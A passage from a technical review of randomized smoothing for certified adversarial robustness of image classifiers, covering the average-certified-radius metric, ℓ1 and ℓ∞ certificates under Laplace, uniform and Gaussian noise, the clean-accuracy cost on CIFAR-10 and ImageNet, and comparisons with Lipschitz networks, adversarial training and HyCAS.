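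Changing the loss certifies larger radii with a much smaller drop in clean accuracy than adding noise. With plain training, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 17 points and leaves certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 practically unchanged, at 23.8%. Consistency regularization at σ = 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by less than 5 points and raises certified accuracy at that radius to 35.9%.

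### The trouble with averaging the radius

Curves of certified accuracy often cross, so one network is better at small radii and another at large ones. Zhai and colleagues therefore also compared networks by their average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve and became a standard measure. Sun and colleagues looked at ten papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that proposed new training methods or networks and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on the average radius alone and did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius.

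Sun and colleagues object that the average certified radius depends mostly on easy pictures. A picture's radius grows by 0.76σ when its p_A rises from 0.99 to 0.999, about as much as when p_A rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because it is still below one half.

They give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, so its votes are unanimous and it is right on half of the pictures. The other is right on every picture, with p_A = 0.9. The constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 votes per picture (0.565 against 0.544), the accurate one with 100 (0.756 against 0.750), and the constant one again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). Beyond 200 votes, the constant classifier stays ahead because its radius keeps growing with the number of votes, while the other's can't exceed 1.28.

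This also proves that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough votes. On CIFAR-10, though, the number of votes needed is impractical. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right on a tenth of the pictures, so with 100,000 votes its average radius is 0.38σ. To match plain training at σ = 0.5, it would need more than 10²⁹ votes per picture.

Researchers who aim for a high average radius may develop methods that neglect difficult pictures. Sun and colleagues found that the newer methods leave more pictures with a p_A near 0, as well as more with a p_A near 1, than plain training does. They also compared how much easy and hard pictures affected the weights. In plain training at σ = 0.5, the average gradient from easy pictures (p_A above one half) was 0.45 times as large as that from hard ones. For CAT-RS, the published method with the highest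 average radius in their comparison, it was 4.28 times as large. A higher average radius does not always come with a higher ratio. Consistency regularization has a ratio of 0.78 and a higher average radius than adversarial training, whose ratio is 1.00.

As a more direct test, they tried to reach a high average radius by neglecting hard pictures on purpose. They started from plain training and made three changes:

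- After a warm-up period, they discarded the training pictures whose p_A was below a threshold.
- Every ten passes, they estimated each remaining picture's radius from 16 noisy copies, and then used pictures with a larger radius more often.
- They replaced the random noise with harder noise of the same length, found by an attack that looks for a nearby noise vector on which the network is wrong.

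The result had the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, ahead of CAT-RS. On ImageNet, the same recipe achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's improvement over plain training.

Sun and colleagues also tested the changes separately, and those results complicate their argument. These are the figures for σ = 0.5:

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
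|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, four copies | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| With discarding and reweighting | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% | 0.672 |
| With harder noise as well | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

(Their own comparison of the separate changes uses a weaker plain network at this noise level. Its figures are identical to those of Jeong and Shin's network, which makes discarding and reweighting look as if they raise clean accuracy by almost three points.)

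Discarding hard pictures and favouring easy ones changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, while certified accuracy rose at all the other radii. The same happened at σ = 0.25, where clean accuracy went from 81.3% to 81.1% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 54.6%. Perhaps the noise had made the discarded pictures unrecognisable, so the network had little to learn from them. The two changes clearly lowered clean accuracy only at σ = 1.0, where it fell by 2.7 points.

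Most of the loss at the two lower noise levels came from the harder noise, the change most like adversarial training. So neglecting hard images in training does not necessarily make the classifier do worse on them at test time, and a higher average radius can come with better results at nearly every radius.

The criticism of the metric still holds. The harder noise raised the average radius from 0.672 to 0.760, but the smoothed classifier lost nine points of clean accuracy, which the average does not reflect. Doubling λ in consistency regularization had a similar effect in Jeong and Shin's experiment, where the average rose by 0.012 and clean accuracy fell by almost six points. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average radius but never learns certain people's faces.

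They recommend choosing a radius first, then reporting the best certified accuracy at that radius over all noise levels. To compare networks without fixing the number of votes, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of p_A over the test set. One network is then better than another if, for every threshold from one half to 1, it has more pictures with p_A above it.

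## Laplace noise, uniform noise and the limits for other perturbations

Gaussian noise suits attacks with a bounded ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm better describes attacks that change a few pixels, and the ℓ∞ norm better describes those that shift every pixel by a few brightness steps. Laplace and uniform noise both give useful ℓ1 certificates, and uniform noise usually gives larger ones. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, the radius that can be certified from votes alone shrinks as images get larger, and changing the noise does not help much.

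### The tight radius for Laplace noise

The corrected version of the privacy argument, which gave 1.61b for votes of 0.9 and 0.1, works for any p_A. With Laplace noise of scale b, an attack can raise the other classes' combined share from 1 − p_A to at most (1 − p_A) · e^{‖δ‖₁/b}. Class A keeps its majority while this is below one half, so the certified ℓ1 radius is

R = b · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) )

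Teng, Lee and Yuan first derived this formula. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, by Yang, Duan and colleagues, gives another proof.

No radius larger than R can be certified from p_A alone. For example, a classifier could check a single colour value and return B if it is more than R above its value in the original image, and A otherwise. Laplace noise exceeds R with probability ½e^{−R/b}, which equals 1 − p_A, so this classifier returns A with probability p_A. If an attacker raises the same colour value by R, A and B become equally likely.

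The worst case here is an attack on one colour value, and this holds more widely. Yang and colleagues consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across the colour values, with a symmetric density whose logarithm never curves upward. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise all qualify. The tight ℓ1 radius is then F⁻¹(p_A), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise in one colour value. For uniform noise between −a and a, this gives

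R = a · (2p_A − 1)

The table compares the three noise distributions at the same standard deviation σ, so b = σ/√2 and a = √3 · σ. The entries are ℓ1 radii in units of σ.

| p_A | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 2.77 | 4.39 |
| Uniform | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.73 |

Laplace noise gives a larger radius than Gaussian noise only when p_A is above about 95%. Uniform noise gives the largest radius when p_A is below about 93%, but that radius cannot exceed a, even when the votes are unanimous. Certifying an ℓ1 radius of 4 with uniform noise therefore requires σ above 2.3.

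### Why uniform noise does better

Yang and colleagues trained networks with each kind of noise at many noise levels and kept the best network for each radius. Uniform noise gave higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise at every ℓ1 radius from 0.5 to 4.0. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59% with uniform noise and 39% with Laplace noise. On ImageNet, it was 49% with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise.

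Part of the reason is geometric. Uniform noise fills a cube around the picture. When an attacker shifts the cube slightly, the only new noisy copies come from the thin slice it newly covers. Its volume is the length of the shift times the size of the cube's shadow in that direction. The worst ℓ1 attack moves along a single axis, so a good shape has small shadows along the axes. Among two-dimensional shapes with an area of 1, the shadow along an axis has a length of 1 for a square, 1.13 for a disc and 1.41 for a square standing on its corner.

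The contours of equal density are discs for Gaussian noise and tilted squares for Laplace noise. So although the Laplace density depends only on the ℓ1 length, it has the wrong shape for an ℓ1 attacker. Yang and colleagues prove that the cube is the best shape against this attacker in any number of dimensions. The best shape for a given norm is called its Wulff crystal. Their theorem for general noise covers only predictions with a bare majority, which fits the left side of the table.

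Training seems to matter more than geometry, though. At the same σ, a fully connected network had the same clean accuracy with all three kinds of noise. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, did much better with uniform noise, and a newer residual network gained even more.

Yang and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed rotation in the space of 3,072 colour values, which mixes all the values. Rotating only the noise removed the advantage of uniform noise, while rotating only the pictures reduced it. They conclude that the advantage depends on how the noise, the pictures and the network's design interact, but they do not identify the mechanism.

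### Counting every vote

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, replaced uniform noise with a related method that needs no sampling. It draws a threshold sᵢ for each colour value xᵢ, uniformly between 0 and 2a. For a of at least 0.5, there are two cases:

- If sᵢ is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the network receives the midpoint of the piece that contains xᵢ.
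- If sᵢ is 1 or more, the network receives 0.5, which carries no information about xᵢ.

For example, a colour value of 0.3 becomes 0.3 if the threshold is 0.6, 0.6 if the threshold is 0.2, and 0.5 if the threshold is 1.4.

An attacker who changes xᵢ by δᵢ alters the network's input only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2a. The probability that the input changes at all is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/2a, so no class's share of the votes can change by more than this. The limit is the same as for uniform noise and gives a certified radius of a · (p_A − p_B).

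Adding up the probabilities is valid even when the thresholds depend on each other. Levine and Feizi therefore draw a single random number and get every threshold by adding a fixed offset to it, wrapping round at 2a. Colour values in an image file are multiples of 1/255, so the random number needs to take only 510a values. The method computes the exact shares by running the network once for each value, which takes about 3,100 runs at σ = 3.5. Certification took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 13.44 seconds for ordinary uniform noise with 100,000 samples.

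This shortcut does not work with ordinary additive noise. Suppose a picture has two colour values and the same random number, between −0.5 and 0.5, is added to both. Their difference stays the same, so a classifier that checks whether the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4 always returns "yes" for (0.8, 0.2) and "no" for (0.6, 0.4). The share of "yes" answers therefore differs by 100 percentage points between the two pictures. With independent noise it could differ by at most 40, because the ℓ1 distance between them is 0.4.

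The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The Laplace figures come from Yang and colleagues, and the others from Levine and Feizi, who retrained the networks for uniform noise. Each entry uses the best noise level for that radius.

| ℓ1 radius | Laplace | Uniform | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 70.5% (84.0%) | 72.3% (81.5%) |
| 1.0 | 39% | 58.4% (78.7%) | 63.1% (77.9%) |
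| 2.0 | 16% | 43.2% (73.1%) | 51.3% (68.0%) |
| 3.0 | 7% | 26.0% (62.5%) | 42.7% (65.4%) |
| 4.0 | 3% | 17.1% (53.4%) | 33.6% (65.4%) |

At radius 4.0 and the same nominal noise level, the deterministic method nearly doubles certified accuracy and has 12 points more clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi attribute the gains at moderate noise mainly to exact counting, which removes sampling error and allows a certificate even when the top class has less than half of the votes.

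At high noise, thresholds help mainly by making the network's input easier to use. With uniform noise and a = 1.5, any noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 could have come from any original value, so the network has to learn to ignore that whole range. With thresholds, it has to ignore only the single value 0.5. Training another network to remove the noise first did not close the gap between the two methods.

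Stability training raised certified accuracy for uniform noise at radius 4.0 from 17.1% to 27.1%. It also raised the deterministic method's certified accuracy from 33.6% to 36.5%, but that method's clean accuracy fell from 65.4% to 55.0%.

(An ℓ1 radius of 4.0 is smaller than it may sound. An attacker within it can take four colour values from zero to full brightness, or change 1,020 of the 3,072 by one step each.)

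Taking into account that an attacker must submit a valid image can also improve all these certificates. A colour value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, but the usual proofs also allow larger increases. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) derives formulas that exclude such invalid images, and reports significantly larger ℓ1 certificates with the same networks and noise.

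### A small change to every pixel

A perturbation that changes all d colour values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to R/√d.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ2 length of a change of 1/255 everywhere | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 everywhere | 1.74 | 12.2 |
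| Steps per colour value that an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers | 2.3 | 0.33 |

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives a modest ℓ∞ guarantee. On ImageNet, the same radius covers only a third of a brightness step, which gives no protection against an attacker who changes every colour value, because the smallest change is one step. Certifying 8/255 on ImageNet with 100,000 votes would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range, even if the votes were unanimous.

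In 2020, three groups proved that other noise cannot do much better. Their results differ in what they assume about the noise.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the noise is drawn independently for each colour value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. The certificate may use only p_A, which must be at least one half, and p_B. The proof constructs a classifier that adds up all the noisy colour values, in effect measuring the picture's brightness. It returns A if the sum is below one threshold and B if it is above another, and the thresholds are chosen so that the two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B.

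Positive and negative noise largely cancel in the sum, which has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every colour value by ε raises the sum by εd. A change of the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to alter the answer. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean, turns this into an upper bound on the certifiable ℓ∞ radius:

ε ≤ σ/(2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B )

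For votes of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 2.24σ/√d and Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d, so changing the distribution can enlarge the radius by at most 75%. With σ = 0.5, the bound is 5.1 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet.

This bound becomes loose for shares closer to 1. Kumar and colleagues give a tighter one for a family of distributions that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise and has uniform noise as a limit. For this family too, Gaussian noise gives a radius within a constant factor of the best possible.

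Uniform noise, the best of the three against ℓ1 attacks, does very badly against ℓ∞ attacks. Shifting the cube that the noise is drawn from by ε along every axis leaves only a fraction (1 − ε/2a)^d of it overlapping the original, and this fraction vanishes quickly when d is large. The certifiable ℓ∞ radius is always below 2a/d. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this bound is a seventh of a brightness step.

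Noise could still be correlated between pixels. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any joint distribution, as long as it is the same for every picture. They require the noise to protect every possible base classifier. Whenever the gap between the top two shares exceeds γ, no ℓ∞ change of up to ε may alter the answer. The argument has four steps:

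1. Shifting the noise by a permitted perturbation can change the probability of any event by at most γ. Otherwise, some base classifier could exploit that event and violate the guarantee.
2. In the direction of the shift, the noise must therefore vary by an amount comparable to the length of the shift, or a simple test could detect it.
3. The permitted perturbations form a cube whose corners are ε√d from its centre. At least d/2 directions of that length are at right angles to one another.
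4. By Pythagoras's theorem, the variances in these directions add up, so the total is of the order of ε²d².

Averaged over the colour values, the variance must be at least

ε² · d · (1 − γ) / (800γ²)

Blum and colleagues also prove that the noise's variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the colour values, so it cannot be concentrated in a few of them.

The factor of 800 makes the bound weak for pictures of ordinary size. For ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, it requires a standard deviation of about 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet, whereas Gaussian noise would need 2.6 and 18. The theorem does show that the required noise keeps growing with the size of the picture, while colour values stay between 0 and 1. Blum and colleagues infer that the noise eventually overwhelms the picture.

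That last step is not quite part of the theorem, because a larger picture also contains more evidence about what it depicts. Doubling a picture's width and height doubles the required standard deviation, but it also makes four copies of each original pixel, and averaging them brings the standard deviation back to its original value.

Yang and colleagues put accuracy into the theorem itself, and they make the weakest assumption about the noise, which may vary from picture to picture in any way. They ask for two properties:

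- **Robustness.** If any base classifier gives a class a share of at least ½ + m at one picture, that class keeps at least half of the votes at every picture within ε.
- **Accuracy.** For any two pictures at least 1 apart, some base classifier has shares that differ by at least q.

If m/q is small enough, the ℓ∞ radius satisfies ε ≤ K · (m/q)^{1/4} / √d for a universal constant K. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the corresponding limit neither shrinks nor grows with d.

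The proof treats smoothing as a map from pictures to probability distributions. The two properties require this map to send close pictures to close distributions and distant pictures to distant ones. If d changes of size 1, each to a different colour value, are combined with random signs, the result still has size 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Under this distance, combined changes have to grow roughly like the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is √d. Any such map must therefore distort distances by a factor of about √d.

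The accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is quite demanding under the ℓ∞ norm. Two pictures that differ in a single colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are already 1 apart, so the smoothed votes must be able to distinguish them, although recognising a frog doesn't require this. If two ImageNet-sized pictures differ by 0.3 in every colour value, they are 116 apart in ℓ2, and an ideal test that knows both pictures could tell them apart almost every time even with σ = 18. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier that works under such noise. Real networks fall far short of the ideal test, since clean accuracy on ImageNet was already down to 44% at σ = 1.0.

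### Using more than the votes

All three results concern guarantees that have to hold for every classifier with the same votes at one picture. That includes the brightness classifier in the proof by Kumar and colleagues, even though it would be useless for recognising frogs. A certificate that uses more information about the network can exclude some of these worst cases.

The potential gain is large, even in ℓ2. Suppose f returns A for every input within a certain distance of x, and that distance is chosen so that p_A is 0.9. The usual certified radius is 1.28σ. For an image with 3,072 colour values, the attacker needs a perturbation of about 10σ to take away A's majority, because nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the perturbation and a short shift barely changes how far the noisy copies lie from x. The certified radius is smaller because it must also hold when A's region is a half-space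 with the same p_A, and there a perturbation of 1.28σ is enough.

The certificate can also use the slope of the smoothed score at x, which is zero in this example. The worst classifier with p_A = 0.9 and zero slope returns A between two parallel boundaries, and the certified radius rises to 1.64σ. At p_A = 0.99, a zero slope raises it only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ. Zero is the most favourable slope, so these are the largest gains possible from the slope alone.

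Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that using further derivatives can in theory make the certificate as tight as desired for any classifier, provided that it abstains when the top class has less than half of the votes. This is possible because Gaussian noise makes the score so smooth that all of its derivatives at one point determine it everywhere. The impossibility results therefore do not extend to such certificates. But on CIFAR-10, the second derivatives alone are more than nine million numbers, which would have to be estimated from votes. In practice, Mohapatra and colleagues used only the votes and the slope. Their gains were significant for ℓ1 attacks and for ℓ2 attacks on a single colour channel, but smaller for general ℓ2 attacks.

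Votes under another noise distribution are easier to collect. In the example above, increasing σ by 5% reduces A's share from 90% to less than 1%, because almost all of the copies land outside the boundary. For a half-space, the share would fall only to 89%. A certificate that uses both votes can therefore rule out the half-space. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves that votes under several noise distributions can approximate the best possible certificate for a given classifier to any precision.

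That result is theoretical, and computing time is an obstacle in practice. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm by Dvijotham, Hayes and others that uses many additional statistics of the base classifier and takes 100 times as long as computing a certificate based on p_A. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes research on new noise distributions as apparently dormant since 2022.

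These certificates do not change the smoothed classifier's predictions, so they do not directly affect clean accuracy. They could raise it indirectly, because if they certify a larger radius from the same votes, a designer could reach a required radius with less noise.

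## How much clean accuracy is lost on CIFAR-10

At σ = 0.25, smoothing lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 16 points, depending on the network and how it is trained and tested. At σ = 1.0, it cuts a typical network's clean accuracy by about half.

### Two sets of measurements

Lecuyer and colleagues trained several PixelDP networks, each designed for a different attack size L. With their settings (ε = 1 and δ = 0.05), the noise level is about 2.5 times L. The table gives each network's clean accuracy.

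| Design attack size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | SVHN (house numbers) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| L = 0.03 (σ ≈ 0.08) | 93.3% | 73.4% | – | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| L = 0.1 (σ ≈ 0.25) | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| L = 0.3 (σ ≈ 0.76) | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| L = 1.0 (σ ≈ 2.5) | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% | 28.2% | 11% |

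(The paper's text has 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at L = 1.0, but that is the ImageNet figure.)

The loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. At L = 0.1, it is 0.1 points on MNIST, 8.5 on CIFAR-10 and 16.2 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. In return, the CIFAR-10 network built for L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of about 60% at a radius of 0.1. The noisier network built for L = 0.3 had higher certified accuracy only at radii above 0.14.

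Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a 110-layer residual network. The column for radius 0 gives clean accuracy.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

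The zeros are at radii above the sampling ceiling. A network of this kind normally gets about 93% without noise, so the loss in clean accuracy is about 10, 16, 27 and 46 percentage points at the four noise levels.

At σ ≈ 0.25, PixelDP's 87% is ten points above Cohen and colleagues' 77%. Part of the difference comes from the network. Lecuyer and colleagues used a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width, which was more accurate without noise and may also lose less accuracy when noise is added. Training also affects the result. When Sun and colleagues trained with four noisy copies of each picture per pass, clean accuracy was 81.3% at σ = 0.25.

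The two papers also count correct answers differently. PixelDP returns the class with the highest average score, however low. Cohen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if sampling confirms that the right class has more than half the votes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, accuracy is 67% under this rule and 69% with PREDICT, which only identifies the leading class, using 10,000 copies. The gap is probably wider under heavy noise, which spreads the votes over more classes.

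PixelDP adds its noise after the first convolution, but this should not help in principle. The convolution has a sensitivity of at most 1, so convolving a noisy image and adding more noise where needed gives the same distribution of inputs that the rest of the PixelDP network receives. Noise after the convolution therefore removes at least as much information about the image as the same noise added to the pixels, although in practice a network may learn more easily from one than the other.

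On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with about 76% for the same architecture without noise. These losses are smaller than on CIFAR-10. Larger pictures tolerate more noise because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. Cohen and colleagues use such averaging to turn a smoothed classifier for small pictures into one for pictures twice as wide and high, with the same predictions and twice the certified radius. The gain in robustness is smaller than the doubled radius suggests, because changing every colour value by a fixed amount also gives a perturbation twice as long on the larger picture.

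### The argument from cost

These figures can be used to argue that noise-based certificates are of limited use. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers clean accuracy. This loss applies across all inputs, including the great majority that nobody has attacked, and the certified radii are still small.

Certifying a larger radius does not always require more noise. In the table above, doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by one point. Doubling it again lowers clean accuracy by another 19 points and leaves certified accuracy at radius 1.0 unchanged, though it raises certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 8% to 14%. σ = 0.25 is therefore the better choice for a radius of 0.5, and improving the training can then enlarge the certified radii without more noise. More noise is unavoidable only for radii above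 the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls in both papers each time the noise increases, and in Cohen and colleagues' table each doubling of σ lowers it by more than the last. No theorem determines how much it falls. Smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its predictions, and two real networks with nearly the same noise differed by ten points in clean accuracy.

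Smoothing lowers accuracy on clean pictures even when nobody attacks, because the classifier can't detect which inputs have been altered and so adds noise to all of them. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Suppose that an undefended network gets 93% of clean pictures right and no attacked ones. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network at σ = 0.25 gets 77% of clean pictures right and at least 42% of those altered by attacks of length up to 0.5. If it gets only 42% of attacked pictures right, it makes fewer mistakes overall than the undefended network when more than 28% of inputs are attacked. If every attack on it failed, it would get 77% of attacked pictures right too, and the break-even point would be 17%.

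Few systems are attacked that often, but it rarely makes sense to count all mistakes equally, because an attacker can choose which mistake to cause and when. If a mistake on an attacked picture does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the smoothed classifier is the better choice once about one picture in 260 is attacked.

Some systems can also avoid acting on doubtful predictions. Lecuyer and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 predictions with a certified radius above 0.05 covered more than 60% of the pictures and were 93.9% correct. Sending the remaining pictures to a person mostly adds human labour rather than wrong answers, but this is still a large burden, given that the undefended network was right on 95.5% of all the pictures.

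The radii are small by most standards. No network in Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table has a certified accuracy above 22% at radius 1.0. Changing every colour value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, gives a perturbation whose ℓ2 length is greater than the largest radius in the table.

Networks may withstand larger perturbations than their certificates guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues attacked their ImageNet networks with perturbations of length 0.5. The undefended network's accuracy fell to 11%, while that of the network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At length 1.5, the accuracies were 0% and 30%. PixelDP's proof cannot certify a radius above about 0.14 at this noise level. The attack averaged its gradients over 20 noise draws, so randomness alone does not explain the result, but a stronger attack could lower these accuracies.

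### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The cost of noise means little without knowing what other defences cost. Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant L (not PixelDP's attack size) also come with a proof. The certified ℓ2 radius, in the version that Brau and colleagues give, is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

L is hard to bound tightly. The simplest bound multiplies the layers' constants, so ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each have a bound of about 58, even if no real input is amplified that much. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, ideally orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length and so keep the product close to L. Training then has to produce a large gap between the scores while the network's slope stays limited, which also lowers clean accuracy.

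*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists results for two earlier designs, AOL and SLL. The table compares them with Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier. The smoothing figures at the three nonzero radii are linear interpolations between measured values.

| Classifier | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, extra large | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
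| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 77% | about 68% | about 59% | about 48% |

The three curves are close, and smoothing has the highest clean accuracy. Better training widens its lead. Jeong and Shin measured 75.9% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for smoothing trained with consistency regularization. Neither Lipschitz network can reach 50% at that radius, because certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows.

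LipNeXt is a newer design, and Hu and colleagues report that it beats earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 in both clean and certified accuracy, so it may match or overtake smoothing at these radii. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from added size. LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training with little computation, and it replaces convolutions with shifts of the image's features by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that, on a single channel with edges that wrap around, shifts (with or without a change of sign) are the only convolutions that preserve all distances. LipNeXt has scaled to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, where it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

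The clearest advantage of Lipschitz networks is the computation they save. They certify a picture with one run, while CERTIFY needs about 100,000.

### Adversarial training

Lecuyer and colleagues also compared PixelDP with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network released by Aleksander Madry's group at MIT. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 87.0% for PixelDP with L = 0.1 and 87.3% for Madry's network. PixelDP did as well or slightly better under ℓ2 attacks of length up to about 1.2, but worse under ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, its accuracy was 69%, eight points lower than Madry's, and at 0.06 it was zero, compared with 22% for Madry's.

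In this comparison, the certificate did not reduce clean accuracy any further. PixelDP and the adversarially trained network were both about eight points below the undefended one, which suggests that much of the loss comes from making a network robust and is not specific to noise. The certificate did require more computation at prediction time. PixelDP typically needed 300 runs to certify a picture, which took 42 times as long as a single run. Its training took less computation than adversarial training, because the noise added only 1.5% to each step, whereas adversarial training has to attack every training picture.

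The comparison probably makes smoothing look better than it should. Madry's network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks but tested against ℓ2 attacks, and adversarial training has improved since 2018. However, adversarial training still provides no certificate.

### HyCAS and the claim of no loss

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine noise with Lipschitz bounds. Their method, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with three parallel streams designed not to amplify changes, and adds randomness inside the network through random filters and random masks on the features. The abstract claims gains in robustness "without sacrificing clean accuracy". These are some of the reported CIFAR-10 results:

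| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 75.3% | 43.4% | 0% | 0% |
| HyCAS, σ = 0.25 | 85.4% | 56.7% | 36.5% | 8.5% |
| Plain smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 65.2% | 41.3% | 23.2% | 0% |
| HyCAS, σ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 54.8% | 36.8% | 12.5% |

The claim about clean accuracy holds only relative to other certified defences. An undefended network of this type usually reaches 93%, and HyCAS falls about 8 points below that at σ = 0.25 and 12 at σ = 0.5. Dhar and colleagues mention "a modest reduction in clean accuracy" later in the paper. In 2018, PixelDP's wide network had 87.0% clean accuracy at nearly the same noise level. The HyCAS networks are also large. The paper lists 57.8 million parameters for the HyCAS version of the 110-layer network and 27.6 million for the unmodified version, which usually has about 1.7 million.

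The certified figures have more serious problems. HyCAS computes two radii for each picture. One comes from the usual vote over noisy copies. The other is the gap between the two highest scores on the picture without added noise, divided by 4, which assumes that the network is 2-Lipschitz. The published algorithm returns the larger radius and its corresponding class. But the two radii belong to different classifiers, and an attacker can change which one the algorithm chooses.

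Suppose both classifiers answer "frog", with a radius of 0.1 from the vote and 0.5 from the gap. The algorithm returns "frog" with the larger radius, 0.5. If an attacker then moves the picture by 0.45, the gap still gives "frog", but its radius may shrink to 0.05, and the vote may switch to "bird" with a radius of up to 0.35. The algorithm would then return "bird", although the picture moved less than the certified radius. When the two classifiers agree, the average of their radii (0.3 here) would be a valid certificate for the combined system, because each radius changes by at most the distance the picture moves.

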